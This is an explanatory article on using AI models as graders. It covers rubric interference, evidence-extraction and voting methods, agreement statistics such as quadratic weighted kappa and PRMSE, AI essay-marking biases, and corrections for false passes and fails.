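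Sending a separate request for each rubric item costs more because the grader rereads the work each time. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested AI graders both ways on 5,003 verdicts that people had also made. Sending the whole rubric at once cut the cost of the OpenAI and Google graders by about 45% and left the study's main conclusions unchanged. Most of the texts were short, so a developer who grades short answers may reasonably prefer the cheaper method. Separate requests also made a model too harsh on the Java exam in Pathak and colleagues' study.

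When a grader judges several criteria together, its verdict on one can depend on the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this "rubric interference" and measures it by comparing verdicts on criteria judged separately with verdicts on the same criteria judged together. On medical conversations from HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria. Because a conversation can have many criteria, only 36% of conversations had no changed verdicts. Repeated runs of the same request agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation explains little of the difference.

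The effect grew with the number of criteria. On scientific answers marked from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's marks moved by an average of 0.20 points when it judged two criteria together and 0.36 points when it judged eight. Verdicts also changed when the researchers reordered the criteria or added irrelevant ones from other conversations. In one example, a smaller Qwen model gave an answer about business ethics 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it judged them separately, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factual support when it judged them together.

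The study traced part of the problem to the model's attention, the mechanism that controls which earlier text influences the next words. While analysing one criterion, the model drew on its analyses of previous ones. Human raters show a similar weakness called the halo effect, where a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others.

The researchers then trained the models to give the same verdicts when judging criteria together as when judging them separately. For Qwen3-8B on the scientific answers, the share of matching verdicts rose from 77.4% to 91.4%. This makes the grader more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. On the medical conversations, before this training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of criteria when it judged them together and 72.9% when it judged them separately. GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes, but the result suggests that the other criteria sometimes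 provide useful context. The study used fairly small open models, so the size of the effect in current leading models is uncertain.

The rule that combines a grader's verdicts into a result can matter more than the wording of the criteria. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), an AI-written checklist passed only 5.6% of correct reports when a report had to meet every criterion. Allowing one failure raised this to 69.4% with the same verdicts. Small error rates add up quickly under the stricter rule. If a grader correctly passes each of 12 criteria 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a perfect report passes all 12 only 54% of the time.

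### Evidence before the verdict

A grader that goes straight to a mark can overlook part of the answer or assume something that is not there. *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) splits grading into two requests. The first extracts the parts of the answer relevant to the rubric into a fixed form, and the second assigns the mark using that form, the rubric and the original answer.

In one example, a school science question asks which plastic stretches most and how to improve the experiment. A valid conclusion and two improvements earn the full 3 points, while a valid conclusion and one improvement earn 2. The student concludes that plastic B stretches most and suggests stating the kind of plastic and the weight on each clamp. The extraction step records a valid conclusion and one improvement, stating the weight, so the answer gets 2 points. A teacher who thinks stating the kind of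 plastic also counts can see that the answer lost a point because the extraction step didn't record that suggestion as an improvement.

Wang and colleagues tested the two-step method on 6,656 school answers and essays with three language models. They measured agreement with human marks by quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The method improved agreement in 9 of 12 comparisons. With GPT-4o, kappa rose from 0.540 to 0.629 on English answers and from 0.251 to 0.344 on essays. On biology answers, where marking mostly meant counting key points, both Llama models did worse with the extra step.

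Extraction also introduces errors. On a sample of 258 science answers, the extracted number of improvements to the experiment's design matched the human count 71.7% of the time. The scoring step can correct such errors by going back to the original answer, but it may also accept them.

Hong and colleagues designed a method called RULERS that also stops the grader from reinterpreting the rubric for each answer. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist once, and the grader then uses that checklist for every answer. It scores each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence from the text. Where possible, an ordinary program checks that the cited evidence is really there. The method then calculates a raw score for each quality, such as organisation:

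raw score = sum of item scores ÷ (2 × number of items)

Four items with scores of 2, 2, 1 and 0 total 5 out of a possible 8, or 0.625. The method converts this to the rubric's scale. Finally, it uses 200 human-marked answers to correct for a grader that is generally harsher or more lenient than people.

On one set of school essays, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, RULERS raised agreement with human marks from 0.458 to 0.708. Part of the gain came from using the 200 human marks to correct the scores, since the same correction raised ordinary direct scoring to 0.541. Removing the evidence step lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.05 across four sets of texts, which is about the margin of error, so quoting evidence may help accuracy only slightly. Quotations still help a person check the verdict, but a grader could accurately quote `sorted(numbers)[-2]` and still wrongly claim that it handles repeated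 values.

Hong and colleagues also tried AutoSCORE, and it usually agreed with human marks less well than direct scoring did. On essays by learners of English, GPT-4o's agreement with human marks was 0.284 with direct scoring and 0.156 with AutoSCORE. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' results on essays. In AutoSCORE, people write the extraction form by hand for each rubric, so Hong and colleagues' forms may have been worse than Wang and colleagues'. Either way, a developer should not assume that the extra step will help with a new rubric.

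### Repeated votes and undecided cases

Language models can give different verdicts on the same work, so developers sometimes ask several times and take the majority. If a grader is right with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance that a majority of three is right is:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

Taking a majority vote over repeated gradings reduces random errors but reinforces consistent mistakes. If a grader is right 70% of the time on a particular case, its accuracy rises to 78% with three votes and 90% with nine. If it is right only 30% of the time, its accuracy falls to 22% with three votes and 10% with nine.

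Peng and colleagues found that extra votes could help or hurt. Most of the gain came within the first three to five votes, and no model gained more than 4.5 points on coding records or 1.2 on research reports. On coding records, GPT-OSS-120B did 0.6 points better with three votes than with one, but 3.6 points worse with nine. It was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the criteria, and extra votes made a wrong final verdict on those criteria more likely.

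Split votes can also show which cases a grader should leave undecided. Deng and colleagues had Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, grade each school science answer ten times. The system accepted a grade only if a large enough share of the runs agreed.

| Possible grades | Required agreement | Answers graded | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| 2 | 95% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
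| 5 | 55% | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| 5 | 95% | 54.0% | 64.1% |

With two possible grades, these figures imply that the model had been right on only about half of the answers that the stricter rule left undecided. That is no better than chance, so the rule was setting aside the right answers. But nearly a fifth of the grades that passed the stricter rule were wrong. With five possible grades, the rule left nearly two-fifths of the answers undecided and raised accuracy on the rest by about five points. A person or a stronger model then has to grade the undecided answers.

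### When the choice of grader matters

In Lin's exam experiment, the choice of AI grader explained only 0.2% of the variation in marks. On RuVerBench's coding records, the choice of grader could change balanced accuracy by nearly 20 points, even excluding the weakest model. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Most of Lin's questions had an official answer, and the AI-written answers were short, so the graders had little to search for or interpret. A grader of a coding record has no model solution and may have to follow commands, failed attempts and repairs through tens of thousands of tokens.

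*Rubrics Carry the Standard* shows that graders differ more when the standard leaves room for interpretation. Using six hand-written yes-or-no checks, every grader passed between 95.8% and 100% of correct reports. When the graders gave a general score from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as a pass, Claude Haiku passed 12.5%, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. The models differed in how readily they gave the top score, which couldn't affect the results of the yes-or-no checks.

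The two studies also measured different things. Lin had no human marks, so a mistake that every grader made would have counted as agreement. The 0.2% covers only differences in how generous the graders were overall, and disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 4.3%. Peng and colleagues compared every verdict with a human one and tested a wider range of models, including some small ones. Their four best graders of coding records were within about five points of each other.

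Even graders with similar scores made different mistakes. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The cases that any two of them got wrong overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records, often treating optional steps as required, but lenient on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. A developer who replaces one with the other may get a similar score but different errors.

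An overlap of 16% to 21% is low, but higher than chance would produce. If two graders each got a tenth of the cases wrong, independently, both would be wrong on about 5% of the cases that at least one got wrong. If Peng and colleagues measured overlap this way, the leading graders shared several times as many errors as independent graders would.

Rao and Callison-Burch found much stronger overlap between graders' errors. They compared ordinary AI graders with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. On criteria with several levels, they examined the errors that one decision model, Jev, made with the most confidence. The ordinary graders gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Combining several graders' verdicts never clearly beat the best single grader.

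Some of these "errors" were cases on which the human raters had disagreed with each other. Others arose because the AI graders were all harsher than the human raters. On essays by learners of English, 36.3% of the human raters' marks were in the top two of five levels, compared with at most 4.2% for Jev and the ordinary graders. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions that the AI graders' rubric did not mention. Adding more graders would not fix that, but writing the conventions into the rubric might, though the paper did not test this.

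## Measuring agreement with human markers

When an AI grader and a person give different marks, either may be wrong. Checking the grader therefore requires human marks more reliable than one person's first impression, and an estimate of how often careful people disagree with each other.

### How markers produce trusted marks

Markers usually first practise on sample answers until they apply the rubric in the same way. Two of them then mark the same answers without seeing each other's marks. Where they differ, they discuss the answer and agree on a mark, or a senior marker decides. They must record their original marks before this discussion, because a marker who knows a colleague's mark may move towards it, which would make agreement look higher than it is.

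Marking every answer twice is expensive. In *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items* (2014), Liu, Brew and colleagues tested the c-rater engine on middle-school science answers. Two people typically marked about 10% of the answers to each question, aiming for a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.90, and settled every difference. One person marked each of the remaining answers. High agreement on the double-marked answers makes the single marks more credible, but nobody checked those marks individually.

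When two markers settle a disagreement by agreeing on a 2, the final mark doesn't show that one of them first gave a 1. A study should therefore keep the original marks, because they are its only evidence of how consistent the markers were.

*RubricEval* used people mainly to check labels that AI graders had produced. Two people independently judged 506 difficult cases and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers tested automatic labelling methods against these judgements and used the one they chose to label the benchmark's 3,486 cases. That method accepted a verdict if four models agreed on it or, failing that, if two stronger models did. Two people checked 160 of the resulting labels and agreed with 85.0% of them, so a grader that always gave the same verdicts as those two people would score only about 85% on the benchmark.

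### How consistent human markers are

Human markers can disagree widely about programs, even though a program, unlike an essay, can be run. In 2024 Marcus Messer and colleagues had 28 people grade 40 introductory Java assignments each, in groups of four who all graded the same work. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 0.667 is the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Alpha averaged 0.2 for correctness and less than 0.1 for elegance, readability and documentation. One assignment appeared twice, and of the 22 graders who did not notice, only one gave it the same four grades both times.

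In *How Effective Are LLM-Implemented Autograders for Programming Assignments Compared to Human Graders*, Lewis and Chen tested an AI grader on data that Messer and colleagues had released, in which four people had marked each program. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two markers rank the work. Between pairs of people, tau ranged from 0.10 to 0.48 for marks out of 100 and from 0.21 to 0.54 for letter grades. The AI grader used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and its tau with the four people ranged from 0.15 to 0.26 for marks and from 0.38 to 0.49 for letter grades.

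Lewis and Chen also counted an AI mark as accurate if it fell between the lowest and highest of the four human marks, and 70% of the AI marks did. This test is easier to pass when the human markers disagree more. If four people give a program 40, 55, 70 and 90, any AI mark from 40 to 90 counts as accurate.

Ofqual, which regulates school exams in England, has measured marking consistency using answers that senior examiners have already marked. Exam boards mix these answers into the work that examiners mark on screen, and compare each examiner's mark with the senior examiners' "definitive" one. In 2018 Ofqual estimated the probability that candidates would receive the grade that definitive marks would have given them. It ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. In every qualification, the probability of receiving that grade or a neighbouring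 one was above 0.95. Examiners in English rarely differed by much, but a difference of a few marks can move a candidate across a grade boundary.

University marking varies just as widely. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of British psychology degrees in which the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory courses.

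For OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians who judged whether the same AI answers met the same criteria agreed with each other roughly 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the subject. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time.

OpenAI used these judgements to check its AI grader, GPT-4.1. It scored each physician on agreement with the other physicians, and GPT-4.1 on agreement with the physicians, giving equal weight to "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 scored above the average physician on five of the seven themes and in the upper half of physicians on six, so OpenAI could reasonably treat it as an additional physician. But a typical physician's verdict may be wrong here, so matching it does not show that the grader is accurate. The check also covered only 34 general criteria that physicians had agreed on, not the thousands they wrote for individual conversations.

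### Quadratic weighted kappa

The percentage of identical marks is the simplest measure of agreement, but it has two faults. It counts a difference of one mark as just as bad as a difference of five, and it gives credit for agreement that would arise by chance. Quadratic weighted kappa corrects both. Suppose that a person and an AI grader each mark 100 answers from 0 to 2:

| | Grader gives 0 | Grader gives 1 | Grader gives 2 | Total |
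|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gives 0 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Human gives 1 | 5 | 35 | 10 | 50 |
| Human gives 2 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 25 | 45 | 30 | 100 |

The two markers agree exactly on 20 + 35 + 20 answers, or 75%. The formula for kappa is:

kappa = 1 − Σ(*i* − *j*)²*O*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σ(*i* − *j*)²*E*ᵢⱼ

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the number of answers to which the human gave mark *i* and the grader gave mark *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected if both markers gave each mark as often as they actually did, but assigned the marks to answers at random. It equals the row total times the column total, divided by the number of answers. For example, the expected number in the top right cell, where the human gives 0 and the grader gives 2, is 25 × 30 ÷ 100 = 7.5.

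In the table, 25 answers differ by one mark and none by two, so the observed sum of squared differences is 25. By chance, 50 answers would differ by one mark and 13.75 by two. A two-mark difference counts as four when squared, so the expected sum is 50 + 4 × 13.75 = 105. Kappa is then 1 − 25 ÷ 105, or 0.76.

If the grader had given 2 instead of 1 to the five answers that the human marked 0, exact agreement would still be 75%, but kappa would fall to 0.64.

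### The thresholds of 2012

In 2012 David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer of the Educational Testing Service (ETS) proposed thresholds for deciding whether an automated scoring engine was good enough to use. Testing organisations still use these thresholds widely, according to *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023).

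| Measure | Threshold | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa or correlation between the grader and a human | At least 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Drop from the agreement between two humans | No more than 0.10 | 0.04, if two humans reach 0.80 |
| Difference in average mark, divided by the standard deviation | No more than 0.15 | 0.07 |

In the example, the human's marks average 1.00 and the grader's average 1.05. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the marks spread, is about 0.72, so the last figure is the difference between the averages, 0.05, divided by 0.72.

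The grader passes all three tests, but the thresholds are conventions. The reason for 0.70 is that its square is about one half, so a grader with that correlation accounts for roughly half the variation in the human marks, but that doesn't make it safe to use. Liu and colleagues call the choice of a threshold for kappa "rather arbitrary". For their low-stakes science questions they used a different scale, which rates values from 0.61 to 0.80 as "good", so a kappa of 0.65 would be good on their scale but fail the 2012 test.

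The thresholds also don't account for how much depends on the mark. Casabianca and colleagues studied a writing question worth 2 of the 43 points on an English test, where an error changes the total only slightly. The same error rate would matter far more on an essay that decides a whole course grade. The thresholds can also conflict. If two humans reach a kappa of only 0.50, a grader at 0.45 meets the threshold for the drop from human agreement but fails the one for kappa itself.

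### Allowing for errors in the human marks

A grader can disagree with human markers because the human marks are wrong. On the writing question in Casabianca and colleagues' study, two humans' marks correlated at 0.823. A program that perfectly predicted the average mark from all possible markers would correlate with a single marker at only √0.823, or about 0.91.

Researchers at ETS therefore developed another measure, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, or PRMSE. It compares the grader with the "true score", meaning the average mark that an answer would get from an unlimited number of human markers:

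PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared difference between grader marks and true scores ÷ variance of true scores)

A value of 1 means that the grader predicts the true scores perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than giving every answer the average mark. Nobody can observe true scores, but a sample of answers with two human marks is enough to estimate the two quantities in the formula:

variance of true scores = variance of human marks × correlation between two humans

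error variance = variance of human marks − variance of true scores

In the worked table, the human marks have a variance of 0.50, and the mean squared difference between the grader and the human is 0.25. If two humans' marks correlate at 0.80, the true scores have a variance of 0.40, and human error accounts for the other 0.10. Subtracting that error from 0.25 leaves 0.15 as the grader's mean squared error against the true scores, so PRMSE is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.40, or about 0.63.

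The PRMSE depends heavily on the double-marked sample. If the two humans' marks correlated at only 0.70, the same table would give a PRMSE of 0.71, because the formula would attribute more of the disagreement to human error. At a correlation of 0.90, it would give 0.56. A developer who has only a few answers marked twice may get a figure that is too high or too low. In Casabianca and colleagues' data, 568 of 11,532 test takers had two human marks.

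On their writing question, c-rater's PRMSE was 0.986, so its scores predicted the average human opinion almost perfectly even though individual markers differed. They also cite a question with a PRMSE of 0.25 and a kappa of 0.86 as a sign that rules of thumb for one measure don't apply to the other. But the two figures can't describe the same scores on the same answers, because by their own formulas a kappa of 0.86 with nearly equal averages implies a PRMSE of at least 0.43. Rounding or a different sample may explain the gap.

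PRMSE has no agreed threshold. It also corrects only for disagreement between markers. If most markers share a mistaken belief about a science question, the mistake becomes part of the true score, and a grader that marks the question correctly will get a lower PRMSE.

### What agreement can hide

Kappa depends on the answers as well as the markers. Suppose that the class in the worked example had been more alike, and the human had given 0 to 10 answers, 1 to 80 and 2 to 10:

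| | Grader gives 0 | Grader gives 1 | Grader gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human gives 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Human gives 1 | 6 | 67 | 7 |
| Human gives 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

Exact agreement is still 75%, and every mark is within one point of the human's. But kappa falls from 0.76 to 0.39, because chance alone would now produce much more agreement. Corsi and colleagues saw a similar effect. AI marks differed from human marks by an average of 5.2 points out of 100 at both Cambridge and Nottingham, but kappa was 0.61 at Cambridge and 0.42 at Nottingham, where the human marks were closer together.

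In an extreme case, almost every answer earns nearly full marks. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.00 and −0.04 between human marks and those of two AI graders in mathematics, compared with about 0.48 in programming. It attributes the mathematics result to the graders giving most answers near-perfect marks, which left almost no variation to compare. The same can happen when a grader marks the work of strong AI systems, whose answers are often nearly all good. A low kappa is then little evidence of whether the grader would catch a bad answer.

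Easy cases raise agreement. If 50 blank sheets were added to the 100 answers in the original example, and both markers gave each blank a 0, kappa would rise from 0.76 to 0.86, although the grader would be no better at marking real answers. *RubricEval* separated its cases by difficulty, calling a case easy if four AI graders agreed on it when they judged it by itself. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84.4% on the easy cases and 56.0% on the hard ones (guessing would score 50%). A test set with few hard cases would have made GPT-4o look like a good grader.

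A grader can also agree closely with human markers and still be too lenient. For example, a grader might always give exactly one mark more than the human on an exam marked from 0 to 12, where the human marks have a standard deviation of 3. The correlation would be 1 and kappa would be 0.95, but every mark would be wrong, and everyone who should have failed by one mark would pass. This grader would fail the third of the 2012 thresholds, because its average is a third of a standard deviation above the human average. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay graders in two languages, argues that when a score decides a pass or a placement, consistent harshness or leniency affects fairness more than agreement about the ranking does.

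Two markers can also agree because both reward something irrelevant. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* that the school essays with higher human marks were much longer but about as easy to read. Longer essays may deserve better marks, since they have room for more argument. But if human marks correlated with length at 0.70, a program that only counted words would meet the 2012 threshold for correlation. If its counts were rescaled to match the average and spread of the human marks, it would also meet the thresholds for kappa and the difference in averages.

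A developer can look for this by comparing marks among essays of similar length, or by checking which features predict each marker's marks. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of psychology assignments, mostly of vocabulary, sentence structure and errors. Human marks correlated reliably with 5 of them, and the average of three AI graders' marks correlated reliably with 20. Averaging reduces random variation, so some of that difference would appear even if the graders and humans valued the same things. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a report on the same project for universities, found that longer assignments got higher marks from the AI graders, while length made almost no difference to human marks.

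### Are AI graders lenient with essays?

*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT as a marker on 50 first-year bioscience essays from a British university. Times Higher Education reported on the study in August 2026, in *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*. An academic had marked each essay from 0 to 100 on seven criteria. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant then marked the same essays with the same rubric under four conditions: each essay in a separate chat, all the essays in one chat, with some human marks to learn from, and with human marks and feedback.

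The human marks averaged 66.1. Only one of the eight AI averages was lower, by 3.6 points, and the highest was 7.3 points above the human average. Both came from GPT-5.1, which gave its lowest average when each essay had its own chat and its highest when all 50 shared one. The average rose by almost 11 points even though the essays were the same, and Kay and colleagues could not explain the rise. Giving the models human marks and feedback improved the results only modestly.

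Times Higher Education mentions a gap of 40 marks between an AI grade and a human one, but that was on a single criterion, organisation. The largest gap in an overall mark was smaller, at 24, because errors on the seven criteria partly cancelled out.

The AI graders gave nearly the same mark to weak and strong essays, which is a bigger problem that the average also conceals. Kay and colleagues' statistical model predicts that the AI graders would give an essay with a human mark of 50 about 16 points more, or 66, and one with a human mark of 80 about 13 points less, or 67.

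Some of this would happen with a second human marker too. An essay that got 50 from one person is more likely than most to have had a harsh marker, and another person would probably give it more. If two humans' marks had the same spread and correlated at 0.70, the second would give such an essay about 55 on average, which would account for roughly 5 of the 16 points. Only one person marked each essay, so the actual correlation is unknown.

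Corsi and colleagues found the same flattening in a larger study, but without the generosity. They used 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities, all of which had gone through normal degree marking. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them in March 2026. The researchers tried 27 prompts per model on a fifth of the assignments and tested the best prompt for each model on the rest. On average, every model marked lower than the humans at every university, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. The size and direction of the error in the three models' combined marks depended on the human mark:

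| Human mark | Average AI error, in points |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above (first class) | −11.9 |

The two studies are compatible if AI graders pull marks towards a middle value that varies with the model and the prompt. In Corsi and colleagues' study that value was about 61, below the human average at all three universities. In most of Kay and colleagues' conditions it was above the human average. A grader like this marks a weak class higher than human markers do and a strong class lower, so "AI marks leniently" is a poor summary of either study.

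The best kappa was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan, all below the 2012 threshold. According to OPRAISE, the combined AI marks fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63% of assignments at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. Differences in the mix of strong and weak work explained only about an eighth of the gap in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. The rest could come from the assignments, the students' writing or less consistent human marking. Each assignment had a single final mark, so nobody could calculate PRMSE to find out how much of the disagreement came from inconsistent human marking.

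The usual remedies did little to improve accuracy. Giving the models the full rubric helped none of them and increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 points. Telling them not to bunch their marks in the middle also helped none of them and made Claude less accurate. Combining the three models gave results close to, but no better than, those of the best single model at each university. All three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. Some of those shared errors may be the human markers' errors, since an unusually harsh human mark makes all three models look generous.

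Correcting the marks afterwards worked better, but the best correction depended on the measure. Adding 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks raised its kappa from 0.393 to 0.459 and cut its average error from 7.39 points to 6.71. Stretching the marks to match the spread of the human ones raised kappa further, to 0.491, but increased the average error to 7.58. Stretching widens the gaps between essays that Claude judged well, but it also magnifies its mistakes. A developer who chose the version with the highest kappa would give students marks that were, on average, further from the human ones than the uncorrected marks.

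Mathew and colleagues tested six GPT and Llama models, without any special training, on school essays and essays by learners of English. On two sets of school essays that had each been marked by two people, the human markers reached a kappa of 0.72 with each other, and no model got above about 0.30 with either of them. The 2012 threshold allows a drop of 0.10, and this drop was more than 0.40. On one of the sets, Llama 3 had a kappa of 0.30 but a correlation of 0.57, so it was much better at ranking the essays than at placing them on the scale.

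These models also avoided extreme marks. Mathew and colleagues read some of the essays on which the models and human markers disagreed most. They found that models often gave some credit to short, undeveloped essays for addressing the question, and took marks off well-developed ones for small errors in spelling or punctuation. They conclude that the models overrate short essays. That could be another effect of avoiding extreme marks, because short essays tend to get low marks from humans, and the models generally gave higher marks than humans did to essays that humans marked low.

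The newest model in that study was GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, and neither university study tested a model released after March 2026. Newer models may do better, but in Mathew and colleagues' results, later versions did not consistently agree more with human markers.

AI grading has worked much better on some essays. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that language models marked Estonia's national school-leaving essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters, and always within the range of the human scores. The study scored the essays by rubric category and recommends that people keep responsibility for the final marks. In *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared AI marking of structured physics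 questions, essays and scientific plots. They argue that its validity depends on how far a marker can judge the work against explicit criteria.

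## Counting false passes and false fails

Two graders can agree with trusted marks equally often and still report very different scores. Suppose 60 of 100 answers meet a criterion. A lenient grader credits 95% of the answers that meet it and 20% of those that don't, while a strict grader credits 85% and 5%, respectively. Both graders agree with the trusted marks on 89 answers, but the lenient grader credits 65 answers and the strict grader credits 53.

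| | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| False passes | 8 | 2 |
| False fails | 3 | 9 |
| Correct verdicts | 89 | 89 |
| Reported passes | 65 | 53 |

Both graders are right 89% of the time, but their scores are 12 points apart and neither score is 60, so checking a grader takes two figures. The false pass rate is the share the grader credits among answers that don't meet the criterion. The false fail rate is the share it denies credit among answers that do. For the lenient grader these are 20% and 5%. Many papers instead use the medical terms "sensitivity", which is 100% minus the false fail rate, and "specificity", which is 100% minus the false pass rate.

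When Deng and colleagues had a language model sort school science answers into correct and incorrect, its accuracy was 76% and its kappa 0.51. Neither figure distinguishes false passes from false fails. When the model graded on a five-grade scale, it was generally more lenient than the human markers and often called irrelevant answers partly correct.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI grader to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. The grader made 8 false passes and 16 false fails. Because these partly cancelled out, they moved the reported rate by only 4 points.

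### How the share of good work changes the result

A pass from the same grader is less trustworthy when less of the work is good. The lenient grader would produce these results on three sets of answers:

| Answers that meet the criterion | Reported pass rate | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 12% |
| 30% | 42.5% | 33% |
| 5% | 23.75% | 80% |

If 60 of 100 answers are good, the grader passes 57 of them and 8 of the other 40, so 8 of its 65 passes are false. If only 5 are good and the grader's error rates stay the same, it passes nearly all of them and 19 of the other 95, so four in five passes are false.

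Suppose the 60% and 30% are the true rates for two AI systems. The true gap is 30 points, but the reported gap is 22.5. Replacing a bad answer with a good one raises the chance of a pass from 20% to 95%, so each point of real improvement adds only three-quarters of a point to the score.

The same grader underrates very good work. If 80% of answers meet the criterion, its false passes and false fails cancel out, and it passes 80%. If 95% do, it passes only 91.25%, and more than half of the answers it fails are good. A developer who reviews a strong system's failures may therefore find more grading errors than real faults, as the physicists did when they re-examined failures on older physics benchmarks.

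### Correcting the reported score

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests, which have the same two kinds of error. In terms of grading, it reads:

true share = (reported share − false pass rate) ÷ (1 − false pass rate − false fail rate)

For the lenient grader, this gives (0.65 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.60, the true share. The correction applies only to the total. It doesn't show which 8 of the 65 passes are false, so it can't correct an individual student's mark.

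A developer has to estimate the two error rates from answers with trusted marks. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the correction to AI graders and worked out how uncertain the result is:

variance = [*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*a* + *t*²*g*(1 − *g*)/*b*] ÷ (1 − *f* − *g*)²

Here *r* is the reported share, *t* the corrected share, *f* the false pass rate and *g* the false fail rate. The grader has marked *n* new answers, and the trusted marks cover *a* answers that don't meet the criterion and *b* that do. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance. For the lenient grader and 1,000 new answers, 60% of them good, the formula gives:

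| Trusted marks of each kind | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±11.5 points |
| 100 | ±6.7 points |
| 400 | ±4.8 points |

If a grader's two error rates add up to nearly 100%, its verdicts are almost unrelated to the quality of the work. The denominator is then close to zero, so the correction magnifies small errors in the estimates.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 trusted marks narrow the interval to less than 10 points wide. The grader has a false-pass rate of 30% and a false-fail rate of 10%, and it reports a pass rate of 30%. All of its passes could be false, so the corrected score is zero and the formula cuts the interval off at zero. If the same grader reported a pass rate of 50%, an interval that narrow would require nearly 900 trusted marks, even with unlimited new answers.

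They also advise developers to start with a pilot of about 10 sound and 10 faulty answers, estimate the error rates, and then mark more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty. For the lenient grader, this rule gives roughly equal numbers of each when 60% of the work is sound. When 30% is sound, it gives 2.7 faulty answers for every sound one.

The correction may not be worth the trouble for a single system. Two hundred human verdicts on a random sample of the system's answers would give a margin of ±6.8 points without an AI grader, about the same as the ±6.7 in the table. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven graders they tried was accurate enough for the correction to beat human marks alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

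The saving comes from reusing the same error rates for other systems or later batches, which is also where the correction most often goes wrong.

### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the grader makes errors on the new work at the same rates as on the trusted answers. Lee and colleagues show that the trusted answers can contain a different share of good work than the new work without causing bias. But they must contain similar kinds of work, because a false pass rate is an average over many kinds of fault.

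For example, the lenient grader might pass 5% of hopeless answers and 35% of near misses. A sample with equal numbers of both gives the 20% false-pass rate. If a stronger AI system's faulty answers are all near misses, the grader will pass 71% of the system's answers when only 60% are correct, and the correction will lower the estimate only to 68%.

When Memon and Mohamed gave GPT-4 a 100-point rubric, it matched the teaching assistants' average on good programs but gave poor ones about 1.7 points too many out of 10. An instructor who had checked it only on good programs would have missed this error.

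Too few trusted marks can make the result meaningless. The catalogue study had only three trusted examples of films missing from one catalogue, too few to reliably estimate how often the grader passed such films. Three of the four corrected figures for that catalogue were negative, which is impossible for a share.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an even harder case, in which a grader looked for defects in the conversations of AI agents that handle transactions. On one batch it flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The formula multiplies and shifts the number of flags, so it cannot recover the missed defects when that number is zero.

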